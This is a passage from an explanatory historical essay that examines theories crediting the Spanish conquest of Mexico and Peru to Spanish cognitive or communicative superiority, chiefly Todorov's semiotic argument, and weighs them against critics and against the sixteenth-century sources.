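# Theories of Spanish cognitive or communicative superiority in the conquest of the Americas, and their critics

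## The conquests of Mexico and Peru in outline, and who recorded them

Between 1519 and 1521 Spanish adventurers and a far larger army of indigenous allies brought down the Aztec empire in central Mexico. In 1532 an even smaller party of Spaniards captured the ruler of the Inca empire in the Andes, and by 1572 the last independent Inca state had fallen. Historians usually explain these defeats by some mixture of steel, horses, smallpox, local politics and luck. Some writers add, or put first, the claim that the Spaniards reasoned, adapted or communicated better than the people they fought. The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov gave the best-known version in *The Conquest of America* (1982), where he argued that Hernán Cortés, the Spanish commander in Mexico, understood and used signs better than the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. Historians of Mexico have disputed this ever since. Both sides repeatedly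 discuss the same few episodes and rely on a small number of accounts, mostly written well after the events and largely by people with something to gain.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

The Aztec empire grew out of an alliance that three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, made in 1428. It took tribute from much of central Mexico and left local rulers in place so long as they paid. Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake where Mexico City now stands, was the dominant partner. Its people were the Mexica; "Aztecs" means the Mexica together with the empire they led. The Mexica spoke Nahuatl, as did most of their subjects and many of their enemies. All speakers of the language are called Nahuas. Moctezuma had been tlatoani ("one who speaks", the title of a ruler) since 1502. He was in his fifties and had a long record of campaigns when the Spaniards landed.

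Cortés was in his thirties and had never commanded in war. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose him to lead a third voyage of exploration to the mainland, then changed his mind, but Cortés sailed anyway in February 1519. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, recorded 508 men, about a hundred sailors, sixteen horses and eleven ships at the muster on the island of Cozumel, according to *How Cortés reviewed all his army and what else happened to us* (1908), a chapter of his memoir in English translation. Only forty-five of the men were crossbowmen or musketeers. Francisco López de Gómara, later Cortés's chaplain and secretary, counted 550 Spaniards and 50 sailors, according to Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel*. The totals come to 608 and 600, so the two men may have disagreed only about who was a sailor. Gómara also lists 200 indigenous Cuban porters, several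 Africans and a few indigenous women, whom retellings tend to omit.

On the Gulf coast, after a fight, the leaders of the town of Potonchan gave the Spaniards twenty enslaved women. One of them, a young woman named Malintzin (the Spaniards called her Doña Marina, and later generations La Malinche), spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. Cortés had already picked up Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck. For the first months, Aguilar translated between Spanish and Maya, and Malintzin between Maya and Nahuatl, until she learned Spanish. Almost all the conversations that the chronicles report between Cortés and Nahua lords went through her.

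The expedition landed near modern Veracruz in April 1519 and founded a town there. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated 30 October 1520, Cortés says he ran his ships aground so that nobody could desert to Cuba, left 150 men at the new town, and marched inland on 16 August with 15 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers. He was already allied with the people of Cempoala, near the coast, who resented Aztec rule and supplied him with soldiers and advice.

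They advised him to go by way of Tlaxcala, an independent Nahua state surrounded by Aztec territory. The Tlaxcalans attacked him. Cortés puts their army at more than 100,000 on one day and more than 149,000 soon after, and claims, implausibly, that his men were unhurt; one modern estimate is that he lost a fifth of them. He also writes that he burned villages before dawn and cut off the hands of fifty men he took for spies. After about two and a half weeks, Tlaxcala made peace. According to Cortés, the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl said that his people had gone without salt and cotton rather than submit to Moctezuma, that they had tried their strength against the Spaniards and failed, and that they would rather become vassals than see their houses, women and children destroyed. The Tlaxcalans became the Spaniards' most important allies. By the time Cortés crossed the mountains into the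 valley of Mexico, he had more than four thousand indigenous men with him, and Spaniards made up less than a tenth of his column.

On the way, the allied force massacred people in Cholula, a city then on the Aztec side. Moctezuma had several times offered the Spaniards gifts and tribute to turn back, but on 8 November 1519 he came out to meet them at the edge of Tenochtitlan and lodged them in a palace. Cortés claimed to have taken him prisoner within about a week, though some historians date the arrest to the following April. Either way, the Spaniards lived in the city for half a year without open war.

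In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent a second fleet, under Pánfilo de Narváez, to arrest Cortés. It had eighteen ships, eight hundred men and eighty horses. Cortés went down to the coast, attacked by night in late May, captured Narváez and persuaded most of the beaten men to join him. Cortés writes that he took about seventy men to the coast and left five hundred in Tenochtitlan, but he had marched inland with 315 and had since sent 150 to found a settlement elsewhere. If those 150 came from the inland force, fewer than a hundred Spaniards can have stayed in the city. The figure of five hundred must either include Tlaxcalans or be a mistake.

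Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in charge, ordered his men to attack the unarmed celebrants at the festival of Toxcatl. They killed a large part of the Mexica nobility, and the city revolted. *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces a passage in which Cortés tells the king that the garrison was under attack from all sides, with fires and mines, but does not mention the festival. Cortés got back into the city in late June, and the Mexica closed it behind him. Moctezuma died in Spanish custody a few days later. Cortés says that a stone thrown by Moctezuma's own people killed him, while some indigenous accounts blame the Spaniards.

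On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to slip away along a causeway, and the Mexica caught them on it. In Spanish tradition this is the Noche Triste, the sad night. Cortés gives the losses as 150 Spaniards, forty-five horses and more than two thousand allies. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), puts the Spanish dead at four to six hundred, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans, and other estimates exceed a thousand Spaniards. Cortés had good reason to understate the losses, since he was writing to his sovereign four months later, with the city he had promised still in enemy hands.

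Tlaxcala took the survivors in. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, by the count in *Burying the White Gods*. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in autumn 1520, and Moctezuma's successor Cuitlahuac died in December, probably of the disease. Cuauhtemoc, the last independent tlatoani, took over a weakened city. In late April 1521 Cortés mustered about nine hundred Spaniards, made up of 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers (men with matchlock guns) and some 700 foot soldiers with swords and shields. No comparable count exists for the allies, and modern estimates range from 50,000 to 200,000.

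The siege began in May. Thirteen brigantines, small sailing vessels with cannon that Tlaxcalan labourers had built under Spanish direction, took control of the lake, and the besiegers cut off the city's fresh water. But at the end of June the Mexica captured some forty Spaniards alive and sacrificed them, and many of the allies left for a time. On 13 August 1521 the besiegers captured Cuauhtemoc and the defence ended. Cortés had him executed in 1525. Even then, as Huber and Schwaller (2025) point out in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, the Spaniards and their Nahua allies were far from controlling the whole region.

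### Peru, 1532–1572

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire at the end of a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won against his half-brother Huascar. In November 1532 Pizarro brought 168 men to the highland town of Cajamarca, where Atahualpa was camped with an army of tens of thousands. Atahualpa accepted an invitation into the town square and came with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings, killed a great many of the attendants and took Atahualpa alive. He paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but they executed him in 1533. Manco Inca, Pizarro's client ruler, led a major uprising in 1536 and besieged Cuzco, the old capital, for months. When the siege failed he withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the north-west, where he and his successors held out until 1572. The record is thinner than for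 Mexico. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews a recent history by the archaeologist R. Alan Covey, who observes that few contemporaries wrote about the last days of Inca rule and that most of the printed accounts come from Spaniards who took no part in the conquest.

### The written record

Writers on every side of the argument quote the same few texts on the conquest of Mexico. The Spanish texts from the conquest generation are Cortés's letters, Gómara's history and Díaz's memoir. The two main Nahuatl accounts are the *Anales de Tlatelolco* (Annals of Tlatelolco), from the city that shared Tenochtitlan's island, and Book 12 of the Florentine Codex. The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún organised the Codex, an encyclopedia of Nahua life. Diego Durán, a Dominican friar, wrote a history in Spanish from Nahua sources.

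| Source | Date of writing | Writer's distance from the events |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, letters to Charles V | 1519–1526 | The commander, during the war and just after it |
| Gómara, history of the conquest | In print by 1552 | Never crossed the Atlantic; knew Cortés in Spain |
| Díaz, *True History* | 1560s; in print only in 1632 | A soldier, writing more than forty years later |
| *Anales de Tlatelolco* | Probably the 1540s | Unnamed Nahuas, some twenty-five years later |
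| Florentine Codex, Book 12 | Interviews in the 1550s; surviving manuscript from the 1570s | Nahua assistants recording old men's memories |
| Durán, *History of the Indies of New Spain* | About 1581 | Not yet alive in 1521; in Mexico from childhood |

Cortés's letters are the only documents we can be sure an eyewitness wrote at the time, as *Burying the White Gods* stresses. He also wrote them to plead his case, because he had defied his governor and needed the king's pardon. He faced a second legal difficulty, since Charles could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or fell in a just war. Reporting that Moctezuma had accepted Spanish sovereignty at the start helped Cortés because it made the later rising a rebellion. He wrote the second letter after losing all his papers in the flight from Tenochtitlan, so even its dates and names rest on memory. The first letter, from July 1519,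 has never been found. Editors print in its place a third-person text that Fitch (2004), in *Cortes Defends His Decision to Conquer Mexico*, attributes to a committee of men loyal to Cortés. The second and third letters reached readers quickly. The catalogue entry *Narrative Letter by Hernán Cortés* dates their printing in Seville to 1522 and 1523.

Gómara and Díaz are of limited use for checking Cortés, because the three accounts are not independent. Gómara worked for Cortés. Díaz insists that Gómara got things wrong, yet he follows Gómara's book almost section by section, sometimes copying it and sometimes disputing it, so where the two agree we may have one witness instead of two. Other veterans help a little. Andrés de Tapia, one of Cortés's captains, wrote before Gómara published, and Francisco de Aguilar dictated his recollections in the 1560s, when he was an old man in a monastery.

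No Nahua text survives from the war itself, and scholars cannot securely date any Nahua account of it to the 1520s or 1530s. Before the conquest, Nahua specialists recorded history in painted timelines of glyphs that prompted a spoken performance, the xiuhpohualli or yearly account, in which the speaker supplied the speeches and the detail. After the conquest, as Townsend explains in *The 1522 Collective* (2025), the people who could read the glyphs died of disease or old age, and the young had not learned them. In the middle of the century, one young man got stuck on a painted record and gave up with the words "And in that year a great many things happened." The conquerors also burned painted books. Sixteen from before the conquest survive, none of them from Tenochtitlan, where they burned the most.

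Alphabetic writing in Nahuatl took decades to become common. A few friars began teaching the alphabet as soon as the fighting stopped, but they and their students needed years to work out how to write Nahuatl sounds that Spanish and Latin lack. It took longer still for Nahuas to write for one another without a friar's involvement. The Franciscans opened their school for noble boys at Tlatelolco in 1536. The first history-writing projects date from the 1540s and 1550s, and Nahuatl texts by and for Nahuas become plentiful only after the 1560s. Only about twenty Nahuatl sources survive from the earliest colonial decades, and they are documents such as census records, petitions, wills and land transfers.

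The later texts still have some value as evidence for 1519. Townsend argues that annalists copied out passages people had memorised long before, since writers who did not know one another tell the story of Chimalaxochitzin, a captive Mexica noblewoman, in exactly the same words. She thinks a practised reader can often tell old material from new. This distinction matters for the Annals of Tlatelolco, whose date is disputed. One tradition dates them to 1528, which would make them nearly contemporary with the conquest. The Nahuatl scholar James Lockhart argued for a date after 1540, and the catalogue entry for the *Anales de Tlatelolco* gives 1540–1560. *Burying the White Gods* dates them to the mid-1540s but allows that the text may preserve a story someone had memorised in the late 1520s.

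Book 12 of the Florentine Codex is longer, more vivid and harder to use. Sahagún's assistants interviewed old men who had probably fought in the war as youths but had never sat in Moctezuma's council, and the two halves of the book differ so sharply that historians weigh them separately. Most of the assistants came from Tlatelolco, which Tenochtitlan had conquered, so they may not have objected to a story in which the Mexica ruler breaks down. Durán grew up speaking Nahuatl and knew things that no ordinary Spaniard could have known, such as the singing at funerals, but he also guessed where he lacked information. He writes that Moctezuma chose the next king of Texcoco from among five of the old king's sons, but every other source contradicts him, and the succession in fact set off a civil war. Durán and Book 12 are the main sources for what Moctezuma thought and felt before he met Cortés,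 which is a reason to doubt theories based on his state of mind.

Dyck complains that scholars have spent most of five centuries asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, and calls the question misleading because, like the conquistadors, it leaves out nearly everyone who fought on their side. The complaint is fair, given the numbers at the siege of Tenochtitlan, but it doesn't explain how so few Spaniards came to be on the winning side. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations without destroying them, and the Spaniards, a small minority of the victors, ended up ruling the country.

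## What it could mean to say the Spaniards were superior

Writers have credited the Spaniards with very different kinds of advantage, often several in the same sentence, to explain how they came to rule Mexico when they were a small minority of the victors. Someone who writes that Cortés outwitted Moctezuma may mean that Spaniards had better brains, or better training, or only that Cortés had heard of Mexico while Moctezuma had never heard of Spain. A fact that supports one of these claims may not support another, so the Spaniards' steel swords, for example, are not evidence of how well they reasoned.

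### Six claims and one test

| Claimed advantage | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Native intelligence | Indigenous people failing, after the same teaching, at things Spaniards could do | Indigenous people mastering new languages, tools and tactics as fast as Spaniards did |
| Learned habits of thought | One side clinging to custom at a cost where the other, no better informed, dropped it | Nahuas or Andeans breaking with custom; Spaniards clinging to theirs |
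| Communication | Spaniards reading and misleading people who could not do the same to them | Nahua lords steering Spaniards; successes that hung on an indigenous interpreter |
| Information | Decisions that turned on facts only one side had | Decisions that stayed the same once the facts arrived |
| Relevant experience | Veterans of earlier conquests reusing methods that had worked | Novices doing just as well |
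| Technology | Spaniards winning where horses, steel and ships could operate, and losing elsewhere | Well-equipped Spaniards losing on open ground |

Cognitive superiority is an advantage in reasoning, perceiving or adapting, whether it comes from intelligence or from habits of thought. Communicative superiority is an advantage in understanding other people's signs and producing signs that influence them. Having better information, more experience or better technology is neither kind of superiority, though it can easily make a side look cleverer than it is.

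Each of the six features can be tested by asking whether the outcome would plausibly have changed if the two sides had swapped that feature and kept everything else. If it would not, the feature did not decide the war, however real the difference was. A feature also fails if the sides never differed in it, because swapping it would change nothing. Several features can pass at once, so passing does not show that a feature was the only one that mattered.

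People have imagined the conquest under different conditions since the sixteenth century. Todorov describes two examples in *The Morality of Conquest*, an essay on French reactions to it. Michel de Montaigne imagined the conquest without the Spaniards' ruses, metal and firearms, and without the natives' shock at bearded strangers and horses, and concluded that the result would have been in doubt. Montesquieu, in the eighteenth century, imagined a change in the Mexicans' beliefs instead. He wrote that if a Descartes had reached Mexico a hundred years before Cortés and taught that nature follows laws of motion, a handful of men could never have destroyed the empire. He considered the gap in weapons minor, since the Greeks and Romans had also relied on bows, and flint cuts much as iron does.

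Todorov prefers Montesquieu and rejects Montaigne's procedure. He argues that metalworking and firearms came out of the same society as the Spaniards' quicker adjustment to strangers, so nobody can remove one trait and leave the rest of the society unchanged. He also asks why, if surprise was so important, the sight of beardless men did not paralyse the Spaniards.

That last question is easy to answer, because Spaniards had been living among beardless people in the Caribbean for a generation. What Todorov takes for a difference in psychology may be a difference in experience. His general objection is stronger, at least on the question of why Spain had steel and Mexico did not. It matters less for a war already under way, because societies can adopt each other's tools and skills one at a time. Mexica warriors quickly began using captured lances, and Tlaxcalans built Cortés's brigantines. Other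 things are harder to adopt. According to *Burying the White Gods*, the Mexica sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had neither the ammunition nor the expertise to use it. A fair swap therefore has to include whatever the feature needs to work.

The test must also specify an outcome. Townsend holds that Cortés's men came close to disaster more than once, but that if they had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded, because Europeans went on to beat other peoples against similar odds. A swap might therefore prevent the fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521 but not its eventual conquest.

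### Inferior by nature

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda made the bluntest claim in *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, a dialogue of about 1545. Sepúlveda was a priest and scholar with ties to the Spanish court who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*. His spokesman, Democrates, says that philosophers understand slavery as inferior intelligence joined to barbarous customs. He argues that nature makes prudent people masters and slow-witted people slaves, and that the masters may justly make war on the slaves if they refuse to obey. He then says that the peoples of the New World are as inferior to Spaniards "as children to adults, or women to men".

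Sepúlveda was trying to justify the war, and only one of his observations would also help explain the victory. He says that thousands of Indians many times fled from fewer than a hundred Spaniards. He does not mention the Spaniards' allies, and although he presents the Indians as timid, he says in the same passage that they waged continual and ferocious war on one another. His description also does not fit the Mexica who fought in the Noche Triste and the siege of Tenochtitlan.

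Sepúlveda's treatment of contrary evidence is worse. The Mexicans had planned cities, commerce and elected kings. He replies that this shows only that they are not bears or monkeys, and that their willing obedience to such kings proves they were born to serve. He also denies that their fine craftsmanship is a sign of intelligence, because spiders and birds build well too. It is hard to think of anything an indigenous society could have done that he would have counted in its favour.

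It is less clear whether Sepúlveda thought the inferiority was permanent. In another translation, *The Second Democrates*, he expects Spanish rule to turn barbarians into civilised men, "insofar as they are capable of becoming so", which leaves open how much of the inferiority he attributed to nature and how much to upbringing. Valencia Constantino, in *La "defensa" aristotélica de la esclavitud*, argues that the belief that Sepúlveda defended enslavement on Aristotle's authority comes from careless reading that ignores his translation of the *Politics* and the Roman law behind his terms. That argument may clear him of holding one legal position, but it doesn't change what he wrote about intelligence.

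The friar Bartolomé de las Casas debated Sepúlveda at Valladolid in 1550–51. The introduction to Columbia College's *The New World* explains that Las Casas reinterpreted Aristotle's criteria for natural slavery to argue that the indigenous peoples were fully human. The council that heard the debate did not endorse Sepúlveda, and the government banned his treatise.

A gap in intelligence as wide as the one he described would certainly pass the swap test, but it is hard to find evidence of one. The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from classrooms that Nahuas and Spaniards shared. The Franciscan Motolinía, who arrived in 1524, recalled an old friar who taught singing in rapid Spanish to boys who knew no Spanish. He wrote that the boys soon understood the friar and learned the songs. Todorov denies that the Indians were naturally inferior and points out that it was they who quickly learned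 the Spaniards' language.

In 1976 the psychologist Julian Jaynes proposed that people in early civilisations were "bicameral", meaning that they lacked consciousness in the modern sense and obeyed hallucinated voices that they took for gods. He thought the Inca court might still have been partly bicameral in 1532. On this account, when Atahualpa faced bearded men on unknown animals, he waited for a voice that did not come. He and his lords could neither deceive nor see through deception, and they "were captured like helpless automatons".

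Jaynes thought of consciousness as something cultures acquire, so he was not ranking peoples by native ability. He also admitted that a purely bicameral government could hardly have run such a large empire. If he were right about Atahualpa, the swap would matter. But the "unsuspicious meekness of the surrender" that he set out to explain is mostly imaginary. Atahualpa bargained for his life, and Inca resistance went on for another forty years.

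### Character and habits of mind

The American historian William H. Prescott contrasted Moctezuma with Cortés in *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843). His Moctezuma is a soldier turned priest who has withdrawn from war and acquired a refinement tinged with "effeminacy", while his Cortés is resolute. Dyck traces a long tradition of histories back to Prescott, in which brave, intelligent and resourceful Europeans act, and native people lose because their culture or environment gave them no chance. EBSCO's reference summary, *History of the Conquest of Mexico by William Hickling Prescott*, lists Aztec political disunity and the prophecy of a returning god among the other causes Prescott stressed.

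A contrast between two leaders is not enough to support a claim about two peoples, and one of these leaders died more than a year before the city fell. Prescott's account of the siege also contains evidence against the wider claim. He writes that the Aztecs would have secured the ground near their capital "had they known much of the science of war". Yet on the same pages he describes them attacking by night, contrary to their usual practice, cutting the causeways and building stone ramparts behind the gaps. The Spaniards could not clear the ramparts until two brigantines fired on the defenders from both sides. When the fleet destroys hundreds of canoes, Prescott says that the victory "proved the superiority of the Spaniards". But by his own account the brigantines were becalmed until a breeze got up, so the battle proved the superiority of sailing ships with guns over canoes when there was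 wind.

Victor Davis Hanson, in *Carnage and Culture* (2001), attributes the advantage to the commander's civilisation rather than to the commander himself. He argues first that Spanish soldiers could show more initiative. Cortés ate and slept among his men, who rebuked him and brought him ideas, whereas no Aztec warrior would have dared approach Moctezuma with a new plan for ships or tactics. His second argument is that Cortés inherited a written tradition, going back to Herodotus and Aristotle, of describing foreign peoples and looking for natural explanations, while Moctezuma "either feared or worshiped the novelty that he could not explain".

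Hanson illustrates Spanish initiative with an odd example, a giant catapult that he concedes was a complete failure. A veteran of the Italian wars persuaded Cortés to build it as powder ran short during the siege. According to the Indigenous account in Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, the stone went almost straight up and landed behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards argued, jabbing their fingers at one another. An army in which anyone can speak up will get both good and bad ideas, and showing a net gain would require counting both. Moctezuma did not decide alone either. Díaz reports that Moctezuma's captains and priests advised him not to oppose the Spaniards' entry, because the Spaniards would then fight him in his subject towns. These advisers were men of rank, so Hanson may still be right about common soldiers.

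The argument from inquiry confuses a habit (looking for causes) with a stock of information (books about foreigners). Moctezuma seems to have had the habit. He sent painters to the coast to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and Durán's informant said that he called in sages from around the kingdom to search their records for anything about the strangers. They found nothing because the records lacked this information.

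Exchanging habits alone might not have changed the result either. A Mexica army whose foot soldiers could argue with the tlatoani would still have faced horses and armour without having either. Narváez's men had the same Western tradition as Cortés's and still lost to them. Cortés may well have been an exceptional commander, but that would not show that Spaniards in general thought better than Nahuas.

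### Reading other people, and knowing about them

Todorov's argument that command of signs decided the conquest is the main claim of communicative superiority. The literary critic Stephen Greenblatt had made a related argument two years earlier in *The Improvisation of Power* (1980). He uses "improvisation" for the ability to exploit the unforeseen and to turn whatever is at hand into one's own scenario. The word usually means acting without a plan, but for Greenblatt what matters is getting inside other people's beliefs and using them, with or without preparation.

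Greenblatt's main case comes from Peter Martyr, a chronicler at the Spanish court, writing in 1525. Spaniards who needed labour for the gold mines of Hispaniola sailed to an island in the Bahamas. Through interpreters they learned that the islanders expected their souls to be purged in cold northern mountains and then carried to a paradise in the south. The Spaniards said they came from this paradise and would take the islanders to their dead parents and children, and the whole population went aboard singing. Greenblatt thinks the trick required the Spaniards to play a part and to see the islanders' religion as a human invention, but one enough like Catholicism for them to see how to use it. He calls this ability "characteristically (though not exclusively) Western".

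One story from a writer who never saw the Americas is weak evidence for a claim about the West. The Spaniards' improvisation in the story also ultimately fails, because the islanders kill themselves or starve once they understand where they are, and the Spaniards lose the labour they came for. To show that the skill was distinctively European, Greenblatt would need evidence that indigenous people lacked it, but there is considerable evidence that they had it. Mexica canoemen lured two Spanish vessels into shallow water and captured them. The historian Stefan Rinke, whose recent book Dyck reviews, argues that Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because they found them useful for their own political aims, which is very close to what Greenblatt means by improvisation.

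Communication does better on the swap test than character does. If Malintzin had interpreted for Moctezuma instead, he could have questioned the Spaniards as closely as they questioned his subjects, and might have dealt directly with Narváez. Cortés could easily have lost his expedition then. But the skill in this example belonged to an enslaved woman who had grown up speaking Nahuatl, so it is weak evidence for a Spanish talent.

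The Spaniards' advantage in information depended on the subject. Europeans knew far more than the Mexica about the world beyond Mexico. Educated Europeans could read Martyr's Latin compendium on the New World by 1511, and in July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures in the town hall at Brussels. In the same months, Townsend points out, the Mexica did not have a name for the newcomers. Inside Mexico, though, Moctezuma was often better informed than Cortés. His people could watch every move the Spaniards made, and by most accounts Cortés learned from him that Narváez's fleet had landed. If Moctezuma had also known in 1519 what had happened to the people of Hispaniola, he would have had strong reason to attack on the coast, while the Spaniards had few allies. That knowledge could plausibly have changed the outcome, without any difference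 in how the two sides thought.

Experience is harder to exchange on its own because information and habits come with it. Rulers who had spent twenty-five years dealing with Europeans would surely have met Cortés differently. But experience alone would not have been enough. Manco Inca had known the Spaniards closely for several years before 1536, and he still failed to take Cuzco.

### Better tools without better minds

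Technology passes the swap test most easily, since without ships there would have been no expedition, but what follows from that is disputed. In a 1992 article that Townsend quotes, the historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto rejects what he calls the conquistador-myth, the idea that Spaniards won because they were better or better equipped "technically, morally or intellectually". He suggests that indigenous peoples might have killed approaching colonisers, apart from a few spectacularly successful conquistadors, much as Pacific islanders killed Captain Cook.

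Townsend asks why the three kinds of superiority have to be accepted or rejected together. She accepts the technical advantage and denies the intellectual one, and thinks historians who avoid the first for fear of implying the second end up saying things nobody can believe. Her military evidence is strong, though slightly weaker than it looks. Indigenous archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows. Cortés wrote that his final campaign had gone on for weeks before he lost his first man, but his claims about Tlaxcala are a reason to treat this with some caution. Townsend also grants that the Spaniards could not have won without their allies.

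Townsend's logic seems clearly right. Inferring greater intelligence from better tools assumes that the people who hold the tools invented them. Nobody in Cortés's company had invented steel or domesticated the horse, and gunpowder came from China. One could defend the inference only by arguing that cleverer societies accumulate more technology over the long run. To address that argument, Townsend turns to the biologist Jared Diamond and his *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997).

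Diamond's argument starts with wild plants. Settled farming supports larger populations, which produce more inventions and, indirectly, more diseases, so a region that begins farming early gains a lead in both. But giving up hunting and gathering is risky, and is worthwhile only where the local plants are nourishing enough. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East had protein-rich wheat and peas, which spread readily along Eurasia's east–west axis because growing conditions there stay fairly constant. Mesoamericans had teosinte, a wild grass with tiny bunches of seeds, and needed millennia of part-time cultivation to turn it into something like modern maize. By the time they became full-time farmers, Eurasia was far ahead. If this is right, differences in wild plants can explain the difference in equipment in 1519 without any difference in intelligence. This does not prove that the two groups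 were equally intelligent, but it removes the main reason for supposing otherwise.

When Townsend wrote in 2003, journals of Latin American history had published almost nothing about the book. More recent historians of the conquest object to this kind of explanation. Covey, whose history of the Inca collapse Dyck reviews, regards the continuing emphasis on Spanish social and technological advantages as an "uncomfortable legacy" of nineteenth-century writers. In his view, their racism has gone, but their picture of a few Spaniards against tens of thousands of Incas survives. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, questions any account that assumes European societies were superior in writing or technology.

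An explanation with unpleasant origins can still be true, and Diamond wrote partly to get rid of the racial explanation. A more damaging objection is that his account is too coarse for this war. If Mesoamerica had had wheat, peas and several thousand more years of farming, everything about 1519 would have been different, including who sailed where, but that tells us very little about which of the differences between the two sides mattered once Cortés had landed. Nor does it explain why Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan, which had the same maize and the same late start, finished the war on opposite sides.

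## Todorov's argument that command of signs decided the conquest

Todorov worked at a much finer scale than Diamond, trying to explain particular choices that Moctezuma and Cortés made between 1519 and 1521, such as what messages they sent, whom they consulted and how they interpreted the answers. Born in Bulgaria, he had moved to Paris in 1963 and made his name as a literary theorist with an interest in semiotics, the study of how people produce and interpret signs. In *La conquista de América*, the Spanish edition of his 1982 book, he says he writes more as a moralist than as a historian and cares more about the present than the past. He did not intend the theory as praise for the conquerors, and he dedicates the book to a Maya woman whom Spaniards threw to the dogs because she would not break a promise to her husband.

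### From three sources to sixty

Todorov first set out the theory in August 1979, in "Cortés y Moctezuma: de la comunicación", an article for the Mexican magazine *Vuelta*. *Problemy perspektywy semiologicznej na przykładzie „Podboju Ameryki” Tzvetana Todorova* (Grützmacher, 2015) traces how it grew into a book. In the article, Todorov compared Cortés's letters, Díaz's memoir and an anthology of indigenous accounts compiled by the Mexican scholar Miguel León-Portilla. After reviewing the usual explanations of the Spanish victory, he offered his own, based on behaviour instead of weapons. He argued that Moctezuma misread the Spaniards' signs and that his own messages to them failed. Cortés controlled the exchange and knew how to exploit it, although he never recognised the Aztecs as people with their own point of view.

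In April 1980, while he was working on the book, Todorov presented these ideas in Mexico City to the poet Octavio Paz and the archaeologist Ignacio Bernal. Both men liked parts of the theory and gave him further examples, such as the two sides' different ideas of what a war was for. But they thought isolation had done much of the damage, because Mexican civilisation had no equivalent of Europe's long contact with the very different civilisations of Asia and Africa. Paz also objected that Todorov had drawn too sharp a line between religious Indians and practical Spaniards, since Christianity pervaded the Spaniards' lives too.

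Todorov used more than sixty texts for the book, but Grützmacher finds the core of the argument unchanged. Todorov included several of Paz's and Bernal's remarks without naming either man, and left out some that complicated his picture, including Paz's point about religion. Grützmacher concludes that Todorov searched the larger body of sources for confirmation rather than using it to test his argument. Todorov accuses Columbus of the same thing, describing him as an explorer who knew in advance what he would find.

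The charge is plausible, though many authors keep their thesis when they expand an article into a book. The book's design is a more serious problem. Todorov says at the start that he will examine only how Spaniards perceived the Indians, except for Moctezuma and the people around him. His comparison of how two civilisations communicated therefore takes much of its evidence for one of them from the conduct of a single court, as others described it decades later.

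### The argument step by step

Todorov does not number his premises, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The causes that historians usually give for the Spanish victory are real, but they do not suffice.
2. The Aztecs gave priority to communication with the world, which means reading signs from gods, nature and the calendar. The Spaniards gave priority to communication with people.
3. The Aztecs prized ritual speech, which prepared them badly for a situation that custom did not cover and that called for improvisation.
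4. Moctezuma therefore misread the Spaniards, and his messages to them had the opposite of the effect he wanted.
5. Cortés gathered information first, and then staged words and spectacles to influence the people he faced.

Todorov concludes from this that the Spaniards won in large part because they handled signs better, though how large a part is not entirely clear. In an early review, *Todorov, Colomb, Motecuhzoma et les autres* (1983), Garcia Mendez takes him to be adding an essential cause to the existing list. Grützmacher thinks he meant it as the key cause, perhaps one that could have guaranteed victory by itself. The historian J. H. Elliott, in his 1984 review "Mastering the Signs", also treated the contrast between Spanish skill and indigenous incapacity as the centre of the explanation. Garcia Mendez's reading is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much the skill mattered compared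 with the other causes.

### Why the usual causes seemed too weak

*Una sinopsis de La conquista de América* (Castany Prado, 2021) summarises Todorov's book chapter by chapter. Todorov begins with Moctezuma's hesitation, which he thinks can explain only the first half of the war, because Moctezuma died before the siege. For the second half, he points to other peoples' hatred of the Aztecs. The Aztecs had already conquered and taxed these peoples, so Cortés often looked to them like the lesser evil. Todorov then adds iron, firearms and smallpox. He accepts all of these causes but says that they cannot explain everything, especially given the numbers on each side.

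Todorov himself, however, has just given a good answer to the question about numbers. He describes Cortés's force as a Tlaxcalan army with Spaniards in support or in command, and says that a typical unit had ten Spanish horsemen and ten thousand indigenous foot soldiers. Once the allies are counted, the victory no longer looks like a handful of men defeating an empire, which removes much of the mystery that Todorov uses signs to explain. His argument also overlooks the possibility that the familiar causes explain the victory together, even if each is too weak to explain it by itself.

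A defender of Todorov could reply that someone had to assemble the alliance, and that doing so took exactly the skill he describes. This is the most promising version of the theory.

The reply, however, shifts the dispute to who recruited whom. Díaz reports that the towns under Aztec rule complained to the Spaniards that Moctezuma's tax collectors robbed them of all they had. The towns were trying to influence the Spaniards, and they succeeded. In a 1988 review of the book, the anthropologist David Carrasco found Cortés "too much a hero" and cited the alternative view that the fall of Tenochtitlan was less a conquest than a revolt of dominated peoples. That description does not quite fit the Tlaxcalans, whom the Aztecs had never subdued, but they too had their own reasons to fight.

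Grützmacher reports an alternative explanation suggested by a colleague, Justyna Olko-Bajer. The Indians could not know what power stood behind the few strangers they met, while the Spaniards knew it well. On this view, the Spaniards had an advantage in information, and differences in communication sped up a victory that was coming anyway. Todorov's theory would then explain the timing of the conquest rather than its outcome.

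### Gods, diviners and human enemies

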